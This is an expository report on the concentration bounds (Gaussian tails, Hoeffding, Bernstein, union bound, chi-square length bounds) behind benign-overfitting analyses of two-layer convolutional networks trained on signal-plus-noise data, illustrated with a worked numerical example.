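# Concentration bounds for Gaussian noise vectors in analyses of neural-network training

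## Signal-plus-noise data and what the proofs must control

A concentration bound is an inequality that limits how likely a random quantity is to land far from its typical value. Many mathematical analyses of neural-network training begin with a few such bounds. These analyses assume artificial training data in which every example contains a fixed vector that carries the label (the signal) and a random vector unrelated to the label (the noise). Early lemmas show that, with high probability, all the noise vectors in the training set have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the signal. Once the training set and starting weights are fixed, gradient descent is deterministic, and the rest of the proof follows it step by step.

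Much of this work is meant to explain benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still predicts well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, credit the term to a 2020 paper on linear regression by Peter Bartlett and colleagues. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, call the phenomenon striking because classical statistics holds that a predictor should balance its fit to the training data against its complexity.

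In a small simulation in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on 20 examples in 100 dimensions, after flipping each label to the wrong value with probability 0.1. The training loss went to zero, so the network fit the wrong labels too. The error on new data fell to 0.1, the lowest rate any classifier can reach when a tenth of the test labels are wrong. With a weaker signal, the same training can fit the data equally well but predict poorly, which is harmful overfitting. The proofs for benign and harmful overfitting rest on the same concentration bounds.

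### Two ways to combine signal and noise

Most of these proofs now use the data model from *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x consists of two vectors of dimension d, called patches. One patch, chosen at random, is y·μ, where the signal vector μ is the same for every example. The other is a noise vector ξ whose coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation σ_p, the noise scale.

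Image data inspired the signal-plus-noise model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses the example of a dog picture, where a classifier can identify the dog from its face or tail but not from the grass in the background.

Cao and colleagues simplified the analysis by giving the noise the covariance σ_p²(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²), where I is the identity matrix. This removes the component of ξ along μ, so signal and noise are exactly perpendicular. Kou and colleagues dropped this simplification and drew ξ from N(0, σ_p² I), which has the same variance in every direction, including along μ. They also separated the true label ŷ from the observed label y, which differs from ŷ with some probability below one half. The signal patch is then ŷ·μ. From here on, this report uses Kou and colleagues' version unless stated otherwise.

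A classifier can fit training data of this kind by using the signal, which also works on new examples, or by memorizing the noise. If d is larger than the number of examples n, then with probability 1 some vector w satisfies ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ = y_i for every training example i, because these are n independent linear equations in d unknowns. Such a w reproduces every training label, including any wrong ones, but does no better than chance on a new example.

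Flipped labels make some memorization unavoidable. The signal patch of a mislabelled example points to the class opposite its label, so only the noise patch can reduce its loss. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) contrast this setting with the model of Cao and colleagues, where the signal determines the label, so no labels are wrong.

The older alternative is the additive model, x = yμ + ξ, which adds signal and noise in a single vector, so every weight acts on their sum. Chatterji and Long used it for linear classifiers, and Frei and colleagues used it for a two-layer network. The inner product of two examples contains ±‖μ‖² as well as the noise terms, so examples are close to perpendicular only if the signal is short enough compared with the noise.

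Later papers apply the patch model well beyond its original setting. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, use it to study training with deliberately flipped labels. Oh and colleagues apply a three-patch version to a strong network trained on a weaker network's labels, and Zhang and colleagues apply a many-patch version to vision transformers trained on adversarially perturbed inputs. All three papers still use Gaussian noise that is exactly perpendicular to the signal.

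### The network and its update

The network has two layers. The first consists of 2m weight vectors, or filters, of dimension d: m of them push the output up (sign j = +1) and m push it down (sign j = −1). The second layer only averages, and training leaves it alone. The output is

f(x) = F₊₁(x) − F₋₁(x), with F_j(x) = (1/m) Σ_r [φ(⟨w_{j,r}, ŷμ⟩) + φ(⟨w_{j,r}, ξ⟩)],

where w_{j,r} is the r-th filter of sign j and φ is the activation function. Each filter goes over both patches and the results add up, so it makes no difference which patch comes first. This sharing of filters is what makes the network convolutional. Kou and colleagues take φ to be the standard ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z). Cao and colleagues raise the ReLU to a power q > 2, and Huang and colleagues square it. The choice changes the later dynamics a good deal and the concentration bounds hardly at all.

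Training minimizes the average logistic loss

L = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i f(x_i)), with ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).

The product y_i f(x_i) is positive when the network classifies example i correctly, and the loss falls towards zero as the product grows. The negative slope of the loss at example i is g_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i f(x_i))). It lies between 0 and 1, near 1 for an example the network gets badly wrong and near 0 for one it already fits with confidence.

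Now fix one filter, of sign j, and let w(t) be its value after t steps. Its starting value w(0) has independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and standard deviation σ_0. The derivative of φ(⟨w, v⟩) with respect to w is φ′(⟨w, v⟩)·v, a number times the patch v itself. The gradient-descent step is therefore

w(t+1) = w(t) + (η/nm) Σ_i g_i(t) · j y_i · [φ′(⟨w(t), ξ_i⟩) ξ_i + ŷ_i φ′(⟨w(t), ŷ_i μ⟩) μ].

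Here η is the learning rate, and the factor 1/(nm) comes from the two averages. For the ReLU, φ′ equals 1 if the filter is active on that patch and 0 otherwise. An example whose label matches the filter's sign (y_i = j) moves the filter towards ξ_i, and an example with the opposite label moves it away, in both cases by an amount proportional to g_i.

### The signal-noise decomposition

However complicated the numbers in front may be, a step only ever adds multiples of μ and of the training noise vectors ξ_1, …, ξ_n. So if w(t) − w(0) is a combination of those n + 1 vectors, w(t+1) − w(0) is one too, and at t = 0 the difference is zero. It follows that at every step

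w(t) = w(0) + j γ(t) μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i(t) ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖².

This is the signal-noise decomposition, which Cao and colleagues introduced. The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρ_i measures how far it has memorized example i. When d > n, the vectors μ, ξ_1, …, ξ_n are linearly independent with probability 1, so the coefficients are unique. Dividing by the squared lengths scales the coefficients so that the term ρ_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖² has inner product exactly ρ_i with ξ_i.

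Matching the two formulas gives the rule by which each coefficient changes:

γ(t+1) = γ(t) + (η/nm) ‖μ‖² Σ_i g_i(t) y_i ŷ_i φ′(⟨w(t), ŷ_i μ⟩)

ρ_i(t+1) = ρ_i(t) + (η/nm) ‖ξ_i‖² g_i(t) j y_i φ′(⟨w(t), ξ_i⟩)

A filter with d coordinates is now described by n + 1 numbers. Since g_i is positive and φ′ is never negative, ρ_i never decreases if y_i = j and never increases if y_i = −j. Cao and colleagues give this as a reason for tracking the coefficients rather than the inner product ⟨w(t), ξ_i⟩, which need not move in one direction. Without flipped labels, γ never decreases either. With them, each mislabelled example contributes y_i ŷ_i = −1 and pushes γ down, so the proof needs a further argument to show that the correctly labelled examples outweigh the mislabelled ones.

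### Reading off the quantities to control

The coefficients alone do not say what the network outputs. The output on training example i, and the switch φ′ that decides whether ρ_i moves at all, depend on the inner product of the filter with ξ_i. Putting the decomposition into that inner product gives

⟨w(t), ξ_i⟩ = ρ_i(t) + ⟨w(0), ξ_i⟩ + j γ(t) ⟨μ, ξ_i⟩/‖μ‖² + Σ_{k≠i} ρ_k(t) ⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩/‖ξ_k‖².

The proofs need the right-hand side to be ρ_i(t) plus a small error. If it were ρ_i(t) exactly, memorizing one example would have no direct effect on the filter's response to another, and the analysis could treat the examples almost separately.

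The final sum is the hardest part to control. It adds up the overlaps of ξ_i with the other n − 1 noise vectors, each weighted by how far the filter has memorized the corresponding example. Each ratio ⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩/‖ξ_k‖² must be small enough that all n − 1 of them together stay small. Most of the requirement that the dimension d be large comes from this sum.

The squared length ‖ξ_k‖² appears in the denominators, so it must not be too small. It also sets the speed of memorization in the rule for ρ_i. If one noise vector were much longer than the rest, the network would fit its example sooner, and that example's g_i would shrink while the others stayed large. Kou and colleagues' proof that γ keeps rising despite wrong labels requires the g_i of any two examples to stay within a constant factor of each other, so that a small minority of mislabelled examples cannot outweigh the majority. Nearly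 equal noise lengths are one of the conditions that keep the g_i this close.

The term with ⟨μ, ξ_i⟩ vanishes in the model of Cao and colleagues, by construction. With the same noise in every direction it does not, and it turns up again in the filter's response to the signal:

⟨w(t), μ⟩ = j γ(t) + ⟨w(0), μ⟩ + Σ_k ρ_k(t) ⟨ξ_k, μ⟩/‖ξ_k‖².

A filter that has memorized many noise vectors also responds to the signal in a way that γ does not account for, because each noise vector has a small positive or negative inner product with μ.

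The last quantities to control are the inner products of the initial weights with the noise and signal vectors, ⟨w(0), ξ_i⟩ and ⟨w(0), μ⟩. These must be small too, or they would outweigh what training adds. Their signs also matter, because they determine which filters are active on which patches at the first step. If no filter of the matching sign were active on a noise vector, those filters could not start memorizing it.

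### Why independent directions are nearly perpendicular

All these overlaps should be small. The inner product of two independent noise vectors is a sum of d products, one per coordinate, and each is as likely to be negative as positive. The terms therefore largely cancel, leaving a sum with a typical size of σ_p²√d. The squared length of a noise vector is a sum of d squares, which don't cancel, so it is about σ_p² d. The ratio of the inner product's typical size to the squared length is about 1/√d.

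The same figure holds for directions alone. If v is a random unit vector, its d squared coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The coordinate axes are no different from any other fixed direction, so the squared cosine of the angle between v and any fixed direction also averages 1/d. In the plane, this barely constrains the angle. For d = 100, a typical cosine is 0.1, which puts the angle within about 6 degrees of a right angle, and for d = 10,000 it is 0.01, which puts it within about half a degree. The argument assumes only that the two vectors are independent and that one of them has no preferred direction, so it applies both to a noise vector and μ and to an initial filter and a noise vector.

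But this concerns a typical pair, and the proofs need every pair at once. How much more that asks for is easiest to see with numbers. Take n = 400 training examples, m = 600 filters per output sign and noise scale σ_p = 1, and let δ = 0.01 be the failure probability, the largest chance we accept that any of the bounds fails. The dimension d and the signal length ‖μ‖ stay free. The values of n and m just meet the explicit minimum sizes in two lemmas of Kou and colleagues, which for this δ work out at about 397 examples and 565 filters. (Their simulation, with 20 examples and ten filters per sign, falls far below both, so the benign overfitting it showed lies outside what their theorem covers.)

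With these numbers, the proof must control 400 squared lengths, 79,800 pairs of noise vectors and 400 inner products with μ. The inner products of the 1,200 initial filters with the 400 noise vectors and the signal add another 481,200. If δ is divided equally among these 561,800 random quantities, each is allowed a failure probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Knowing the typical size of an inner product is not enough to bound the probability of events that rare.

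## Gaussian, Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds, and the union bound

The simplest tail bounds use only averages. If a random variable X is never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X]/t, where E[X] is the average of X, because values of t or more contribute at least t·P(X ≥ t) to that average. Applying this to the squared distance between a variable Y and its mean gives Chebyshev's inequality, P(|Y − E[Y]| ≥ t) ≤ s²/t², where s is the standard deviation of Y.

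Chebyshev's inequality is far too weak for rare events. In the running example, the bound on each random quantity may fail with probability at most about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Chebyshev's bound is that small only when t is at least about 7,500 standard deviations. When σ_p = 1, the inner product of two noise vectors has standard deviation √d, and their squared lengths are about d. So Chebyshev's inequality cannot show that the inner product is smaller than the squared length until d exceeds about 56 million.

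The central limit theorem alone is not accurate enough to bound very small tail probabilities. The inner product is a sum of d independent terms, so it is roughly Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable falls more than six standard deviations from its mean with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁹. *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) uses the Berry–Esseen theorem to bound the error of this approximation by ρ/√d, where ρ is the average cubed absolute value of a term, measured in standard deviations. For products of two independent Gaussians, ρ is 8/π, so at d = 10,000 the error could be as large as 0.025, more than a million times the probability being estimated.

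If we know only the variance, we can't improve much on Chebyshev's inequality. Rakhlin (2024), in *Mathematical Statistics*, cites a result of Olivier Catoni that for some distributions an average of independent samples deviates from its mean almost as much as Chebyshev's inequality allows. Sharper bounds need more information about the tails, which we have for Gaussian noise.

### The exponential-moment method

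For any λ > 0, X ≥ t exactly when e^{λX} ≥ e^{λt}. Markov's inequality for the variable e^{λX} therefore gives

P(X ≥ t) ≤ e^{−λt} E[e^{λX}].

The average E[e^{λX}], as a function of λ, is the moment generating function of X. Since the inequality holds for every positive λ, we can choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Most people call this approach the Chernoff method, though Rakhlin calls it Cramér–Chernoff and Tropp (2021), in *Probability in High Dimensions*, calls it the Laplace transform method. Vershynin credits Sergei Bernstein with pioneering it.

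The method suits sums of independent variables particularly well. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations, so we can bound the tail of a sum of d independent terms by bounding each term's moment generating function. The resulting bound loses little, at least for large sums. Tropp points to Cramér's theorem, by which the exponent from this method is asymptotically exact for averages of independent, identically distributed variables.

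Take a Gaussian variable Z with mean zero and variance s². Completing the square in the integral gives E[e^{λZ}] = e^{λ²s²/2}, so P(Z ≥ t) is at most exp(−λt + λ²s²/2). The exponent is smallest at λ = t/s², where it equals −t²/(2s²). The same bound holds for −Z, and adding the two gives

P(|Z| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2s²)).

This bound falls to 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ at t = 6.1s, whereas Chebyshev's inequality reaches that value only at t = 7,500s. The exact Gaussian tail probability reaches it at about t = 5.6s. At 6.1s the bound overstates the true probability about sixteenfold, but the proofs use the threshold, which is only 8% too high.

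The inner product of a noise vector with μ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian and this bound applies to it directly.

### Sub-Gaussian variables and Hoeffding's inequality

The training proofs also have to control counts, such as the number of examples labelled +1. A count is a sum of variables that equal 0 or 1. These variables are not Gaussian, but they are bounded, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that this is enough for a Gaussian-type tail. If X_1, …, X_n are independent, each X_i lies in an interval [a_i, b_i], and S is their sum, then

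P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/Σ_i (b_i − a_i)²).

Tropp's proof takes the logarithm of the moment generating function of X_i − E[X_i]. This logarithm and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of a reweighted version of X_i, which still lies in [a_i, b_i]. A variable on that interval has variance at most (b_i − a_i)²/4, attained when it takes each endpoint with probability one half. Integrating twice bounds the moment generating function by exp(λ²(b_i − a_i)²/8), which is that of a centered Gaussian with variance (b_i − a_i)²/4. The rest of the proof is the same as in the Gaussian case.

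Vershynin illustrates the improvement with coin tosses. The probability of getting at least three quarters heads in N fair tosses is at most 4/N by Chebyshev's inequality and at most exp(−N/8) by Hoeffding's. For 400 tosses, the number of labels in the running example, the two bounds are 0.01 and 2 × 10⁻²².

Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the ranges of the variables, so it is loose when a variable has a wide range but a small variance. For example, if a label has probability 0.1 of being wrong, the 0-or-1 variable that records the error has variance 0.09, but Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound as it would for a variance of 0.25. A version of Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables uses the variance. If every term stays within B of its mean and the sum has variance V, the bound is 2 exp(−(t²/2)/(V + Bt/3)). For events of probability one half, such as a label being +1,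 the variance is already 0.25, so Bernstein's inequality gives no improvement.

Bounded and Gaussian variables both belong to the class of sub-Gaussian variables. The sub-Gaussian norm of X, written ‖X‖_ψ2, is the smallest K > 0 for which

E[exp(X²/K²)] ≤ 2,

and X is sub-Gaussian if such a K exists. By Markov's inequality, a variable with norm K satisfies P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/K²). A Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s has norm s√(8/3), or about 1.63s. A variable that never exceeds B in absolute value has norm at most 1.21B. Vershynin proves that the implication also runs the other way, up to a constant factor: any variable with a tail of this shape has a finite norm. If its mean is zero as well, its moment generating function is at most exp(CK²λ²) for every λ, where C is an absolute constant, meaning a fixed number that does not depend on the distribution.

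This last property is all that the exponential-moment method needs, and it leads to the general form of Hoeffding's inequality. If X_1, …, X_d are independent with mean zero and sub-Gaussian norms of at most K, and a_1, …, a_d are fixed weights, then

P(|Σ_i a_i X_i| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c t²/(K² Σ_i a_i²)),

where c > 0 is another absolute constant. Chatterji and Long use this form because they do not assume Gaussian noise. They assume only that each example's noise is a rotation of a vector with independent, mean-zero coordinates of sub-Gaussian norm at most 1, with enough total variance. The price is that nobody specifies c, so the resulting conditions on d and n contain constants described only as "large enough". Rakhlin keeps track of constants by working with a different measure, the smallest s² for which E[e^{λX}] ≤ e^{s²λ²/2} at every λ. For a Gaussian this is just the variance.

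### Squares and products of Gaussians

The squared length of a noise vector is a sum of d squared Gaussians, and the inner product of two noise vectors is a sum of d products of independent Gaussians. These squares and products are not sub-Gaussian, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the sums.

For a standard Gaussian g, the square g² exceeds t when |g| exceeds √t, and the probability of this falls roughly like exp(−t/2). A sub-Gaussian tail has t² in the exponent instead of t, so it falls much faster far from the mean. For example, g² exceeds 36 with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹, while a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance as g² exceeds 36 with probability below 10⁻¹³⁰.

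The moment generating function shows the same thing. For λ < 1/2,

E[e^{λg²}] = 1/√(1 − 2λ),

and from λ = 1/2 onwards the average is infinite, because e^{λg²} then grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density e^{−g²/2} shrinks. For a product gg′ of two independent standard Gaussians, first hold g′ fixed. Then gg′ is Gaussian with variance g′², so the average of e^{λgg′} over g is exp(λ²g′²/2). Averaging over g′ too gives 1/√(1 − λ²), which becomes infinite when |λ| reaches 1. A mean-zero sub-Gaussian variable has a finite moment generating function at every λ, so gg′ cannot be one.

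These variables are sub-exponential instead. The sub-exponential norm ‖X‖_ψ1 is the smallest K > 0 for which

E[exp(|X|/K)] ≤ 2,

and a variable with norm K satisfies P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/K). Comparing the two definitions shows that ‖X²‖_ψ1 equals ‖X‖_ψ2² exactly.

Vershynin shows that ‖XY‖_ψ1 ≤ ‖X‖_ψ2 ‖Y‖_ψ2, even if X and Y are dependent. For the proof, we can rescale X and Y so that both sub-Gaussian norms are 1. Since |XY| ≤ X²/2 + Y²/2, we have exp(|XY|) ≤ exp(X²/2)·exp(Y²/2), and the same inequality bounds this product by (exp(X²) + exp(Y²))/2. Both exponentials have expectation at most 2, so E exp(|XY|) ≤ 2, which means that ‖XY‖_ψ1 ≤ 1.

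Each coordinate of a noise vector has sub-Gaussian norm σ_p√(8/3). Its square therefore has sub-exponential norm 8σ_p²/3, and the product of coordinates from two noise vectors has at most that norm.

### Bernstein's inequality and its two regimes

Bernstein's inequality does for sub-exponential variables what Hoeffding's does for sub-Gaussian ones. If X_1, …, X_d are independent with mean zero and sub-exponential norms K_1, …, K_d, then

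P(|Σ_i X_i| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c · min(t²/Σ_i K_i², t/max_i K_i)).

Squared coordinates do not have mean zero, so the proofs subtract the mean σ_p² from each before applying the inequality. This raises the norm by at most a constant factor.

The minimum in Bernstein's bound comes from a limit on λ. A mean-zero sub-exponential variable has a moment generating function of at most exp(CK_i²λ²), like a sub-Gaussian variable, but only while |λ| is below a constant multiple of 1/K_i. The exponential-moment method therefore minimizes −λt + Cλ²Σ_i K_i² over a limited range of λ. When t is small, the best λ is proportional to t/Σ_i K_i² and lies inside the range, which gives a Gaussian tail. When t is large, that value is outside the range, so the best choice is the largest permitted λ. This λ does not grow with t, so the exponent is only linear in t.

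The linear part is unavoidable because a single sub-exponential term can have a tail that heavy. Vershynin finds it surprising that, in this regime, the sum's tail is no heavier than that of the term with the largest norm. Very large deviations tend to come from a few extreme terms, while moderate ones come from many small contributions.

If all d norms equal K, the two expressions in the minimum are equal at t = dK, and the Gaussian regime covers all smaller deviations. For a noise vector, dK is of the same order as the squared length. The proofs typically require the squared length to be between half and one and a half times σ_p²d. This allows a deviation of σ_p²d/2, which is inside the Gaussian regime. The exponent is then a constant times d, so the probability that the squared length falls outside this range decreases exponentially with the dimension.

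For inner products, the proofs need a finer scale, so they fix a small failure probability p and bound the deviation. In the Gaussian regime this bound is of order K√(d log(2/p)), where log is the natural logarithm. It is below dK only if d is larger than a constant times log(2/p). Many theorems about training therefore require d to exceed a constant times log(n/δ), or log(mn/δ) when the initial filters are also involved. In the running example log(2/p) is 18.5, and with Rakhlin's explicit constants for squared Gaussians the Gaussian regime begins at d of about 150. This requirement is mild, and d must be far larger for other reasons.

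Chatterji and Long avoid products of Gaussians when bounding inner products by holding one noise vector, ξ_k, fixed. ⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩ is then a weighted sum of the coordinates of ξ_i, with the coordinates of ξ_k as weights, and the general Hoeffding inequality applies. The sum of squared weights is ‖ξ_k‖², so they still need Bernstein's inequality to show that ξ_k is not unusually long.

### The union bound

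The inequalities so far each concern one random quantity. The union bound extends them to many at once. For any events E_1, …, E_N,

P(at least one E_i occurs) ≤ P(E_1) + … + P(E_N).

This holds because the number of events that occur is at least 1 whenever any of them occurs. The probability that at least one occurs is therefore at most the expected number that occur, which is the sum on the right.

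Let E_i be the event that the i-th of N quantities violates its bound. If each E_i has probability at most δ/N, then all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of a training proof relies on this good event.

It remains to turn a tail bound into a threshold. For a Gaussian quantity with standard deviation s, setting 2 exp(−t²/(2s²)) equal to δ/N and solving for t gives

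t = s√(2 log(2N/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all N quantities stay below this threshold in absolute value. The threshold depends on N only through the square root of a logarithm. With δ = 0.01, it is 3.3 standard deviations for a single quantity, 4.8 for 400 and 6.1 for all 561,800 in the running example.

Chebyshev's inequality instead gives t = s√(N/δ), which grows polynomially in N. The thresholds are then 10, 200 and 7,500 standard deviations. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the Chebyshev threshold by ten but raises the Gaussian one only from 6.1 to 6.8.

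Bernstein's inequality inverts in the same way. Writing u = log(2N/δ), we get that with probability at least 1 − δ every one of N sums is at most

C(√(u Σ_i K_i²) + u · max_i K_i)

in absolute value. With d terms of equal norm K, this is CK(√(du) + u). The first term dominates as soon as d exceeds u, and the cost of the N events is again the square root of a logarithm.

The union bound holds even when the events are dependent, as they are here, because the 79,800 pairwise inner products come from only 400 noise vectors. If ξ_1 is unusually long, all 399 inner products that involve it tend to be larger in absolute value. Within each sum, the exponential-moment method uses independence across the d coordinates to write the expectation of a product as a product of expectations.

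The union bound is nearly exact for independent rare events. If N independent events each have probability δ/N with δ = 0.01, the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.00995, and the union bound gives 0.01. The threshold also has to grow with N in the independent case because, as Vershynin notes, the largest of N independent standard Gaussians averages about √(2 log N) in absolute value when N is large. The union bound can greatly overstate the probability when events are strongly dependent, but correcting for this would lower the threshold only modestly. If all 561,800 quantities were copies of a single Gaussian, the right threshold would fall from 6.1 to 3.3 standard deviations, less than a factor of two.

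For the same reason, the exact count of events and the exact division of δ matter little. Counting n² = 160,000 ordered pairs of noise vectors instead of the 79,800 distinct pairs raises the Gaussian threshold by 2%. Chatterji and Long allot δ/6 to each of five groups of bounds. Their good event includes a sixth property, that some linear classifier fits all the training data, but this follows from the bounds on lengths and inner products and needs no share of δ.

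The table matches each quantity in the patch model to its inequality. It includes three kinds of counts that were not among the 561,800 quantities. These counts add 1,601 events and move the threshold of 6.1 standard deviations by less than a thousandth.

| Quantity | Distribution | Tool | Number of events (running example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of a noise vector, ‖ξ_i‖² | Sum of d squared Gaussians | Bernstein | n = 400 |
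| Inner product of two noise vectors, ⟨ξ_i, ξ_k⟩ | Sum of d products of independent Gaussians | Bernstein, or Hoeffding with one vector held fixed | n(n − 1)/2 = 79,800 |
| Inner product of noise and signal, ⟨ξ_i, μ⟩ | Gaussian, variance σ_p²‖μ‖² | Gaussian tail | n = 400 |
| Inner product of an initial filter and the signal, ⟨w(0), μ⟩ | Gaussian, variance σ_0²‖μ‖² | Gaussian tail | 2m = 1,200 |
| Inner product of an initial filter and a noise vector, ⟨w(0), ξ_i⟩ | Gaussian with variance σ_0²‖ξ_i‖² once ξ_i is fixed | Gaussian tail, with the bound on ‖ξ_i‖² | 2mn = 480,000 |
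| Number of examples labelled +1 | Sum of n variables equal to 0 or 1 | Hoeffding | 1 |
| Number of filters of sign y_i initially active on ξ_i | Sum of m variables equal to 0 or 1 once ξ_i is fixed | Hoeffding | n = 400 |
| Number of examples with label j on whose noise a given filter of sign j is initially active | Sum of n variables equal to 0 or 1 once the filter is fixed | Hoeffding | 2m = 1,200 |

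## Lengths and pairwise inner products of noise vectors

Kou and colleagues put their bounds on the noise vectors into a single lemma, whose first two parts concern the noise alone. If d is at least a constant times log(6n/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every noise vector satisfies

σ_p² d/2 ≤ ‖ξ_i‖² ≤ 3σ_p² d/2,

and every two different noise vectors satisfy

|⟨ξ_i, ξ_k⟩| ≤ 2σ_p² √(d log(6n²/δ)).

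A third part of the lemma bounds the noise vectors' inner products with μ, and each part may fail with probability at most δ/3. Cao and colleagues' earlier version omits the third part because their noise is exactly perpendicular to the signal. They divide δ by two instead of three, so their logarithm is log(4n²/δ).

Both papers state the inner-product bound "for all i, i′", which includes i = i′. The inner product of a noise vector with itself is its squared length, which is at least σ_p² d/2 by the first part. This exceeds the stated bound when d > 16 log(6n²/δ), or about 294 in the running example, so the two parts would contradict each other in any dimension of interest. The proofs in both papers assume i ≠ i′, so only the wording needs correcting.

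The noise scale multiplies every quantity here by σ_p², so the derivations below take σ_p = 1.

### Squared lengths

The squared length of a noise vector is then the sum Y of the squares of d independent standard Gaussians, which has the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Each square g² has mean 1 and variance E[g⁴] − 1 = 2, so Y has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The standard deviation grows more slowly than the mean, so it is 14% of the mean at d = 100 but 1.4% at d = 10,000.

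Kou and colleagues apply Bernstein's inequality to this sum. With u = log(6n/δ), it shows that |Y − d| is at most C(√(du) + u), except with probability at most δ/(3n). The condition on d ensures that d exceeds both u and 16C²u. Since d > u, √(du) is larger than u, so the deviation is at most 2C√(du). Since d > 16C²u, this bound is at most d/2, which gives the claimed interval. By a union bound, the probability that any of the n vectors violates it is at most δ/3.

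This argument gives the right form of the condition, d ≥ C′ log(n/δ), but with C unspecified it cannot tell us whether d has to be a hundred or a million. Rakhlin derives a version with explicit constants: for 0 < ε < 1,

P(|Y − d| ≥ εd) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/8).

At ε = 1/2 the right-hand side is 2 exp(−d/32). If we had to control only the lengths, we could allot all of δ to them, and 2n exp(−d/32) ≤ δ would suffice, or equivalently d ≥ 32 log(2n/δ). In the running example, log(2n/δ) is 11.3, so the condition is d ≥ 362.

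Rakhlin notes that the 8 can be improved. The usual way to improve it is with a pair of bounds from Laurent and Massart (2000), in *Adaptive Estimation of a Quadratic Functional by Model Selection*, a paper about estimating the squared norm of an unknown signal from Gaussian observations. For every x > 0,

P(Y ≥ d + 2√(dx) + 2x) ≤ e^{−x},

P(Y ≤ d − 2√(dx)) ≤ e^{−x}.

Only the upper bound needs the extra term 2x, because a squared standard Gaussian can be far above its mean of 1 but never more than 1 below it.

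Both bounds come from the exponential-moment method. For the upper bound, the logarithm of the moment generating function of g² − 1 is −λ − ½ log(1 − 2λ). The linear term in the power series of −½ log(1 − 2λ) cancels the −λ, leaving ½ Σ_{k≥2} (2λ)^k/k. Replacing each 1/k by 1/2 bounds this from above by a geometric series with sum λ²/(1 − 2λ). The corresponding bound for Y − d is dλ²/(1 − 2λ).

A lemma in Rakhlin's notes converts any bound of this shape into a tail bound. Suppose that for 0 < λ < 1/b

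log E[e^{λX}] ≤ (v²λ²/2)/(1 − bλ).

Then P(X ≥ √(2v²x) + bx) ≤ e^{−x} for every x > 0, because setting λ = √(2x)/(v + b√(2x)) in the exponential-moment bound makes the exponent exactly −x. The squared length has v² = 2d and b = 2, which gives Laurent and Massart's upper bound.

The lower bound is easier to prove. For s > 0, the logarithm of E[e^{−s(g² − 1)}] is s − ½ log(1 + 2s), which is at most s² because log(1 + z) ≥ z − z²/2 for positive z. So P(Y ≤ d − t) is at most exp(−st + ds²). Choosing s = t/(2d) minimizes this bound and gives exp(−t²/(4d)), which equals e^{−x} when t = 2√(dx).

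Now give each of the 2n tails a failure probability of δ/(2n), so that x = log(2n/δ). The squared lengths all stay below 3d/2 if 2√(dx) + 2x ≤ d/2. With r = √(x/d) this reads 2r + 2r² ≤ 1/2, which holds for r up to (√2 − 1)/2. The condition on the dimension is therefore

d ≥ (12 + 8√2) log(2n/δ) ≈ 23.3 log(2n/δ),

and in the running example d = 264 is enough. The lower end of the interval is less demanding and needs only 16 log(2n/δ), or 181. If the lengths get only a third of δ, as in the lemma, the requirement rises from 264 to 289.

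Minimizing over λ exactly, instead of using the geometric series, lowers the constant only from 23.3 to 21.2, and by Cramér's theorem no smaller constant works when the failure probability is very small. At δ = 0.01, the exact chi-square probabilities would allow d of about 170. Either way, a few hundred dimensions are enough for 400 examples, and because the condition is logarithmic in n, a few hundred more would be enough for millions.

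The limits 1/2 and 3/2 are arbitrary. By the same calculation, d ≥ 440 log(2n/δ), or about 5,000 in the running example, is enough to keep every squared length within 10% of d. The training proofs use the wider interval because they can absorb constant factors. The squared length sets the speed at which a filter memorizes an example, so by the lemma, differences in length change these speeds by at most a factor of three.

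Chatterji and Long make weaker assumptions about the noise and get a wider interval. If the average squared length of the noise is at least κd, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1, they show that its squared length lies between κd/2 and 4d. For whole examples, which include the signal, they also assume that ‖μ‖² is small compared with d, and the interval becomes κd/8 to 10d. For this step, the dimension must again be at least a constant times log(n/δ).

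### The thin shell

The squared length Y fluctuates by about √(2d), which grows with d, but the fluctuation in the length stays about constant. When Y is near d, a change in Y changes √Y by about 1/(2√d) times as much, so a fluctuation of √(2d) in the squared length becomes one of √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2 in the length. With the noise scale restored, a noise vector has length about σ_p√d with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ_p, whether d is a hundred or a million. Vershynin calls this the thin shell phenomenon, since almost all the vectors lie in a shell of fixed thickness around a sphere whose radius grows with d.

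When d is large, a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions rarely lies near the origin, even though its density is highest there, because the region near the origin has very little volume. The density at distance r is proportional to exp(−r²/2), and the area of the sphere of radius r is proportional to r^{d−1}. Their product peaks at r = √(d − 1) and falls off quickly on both sides.

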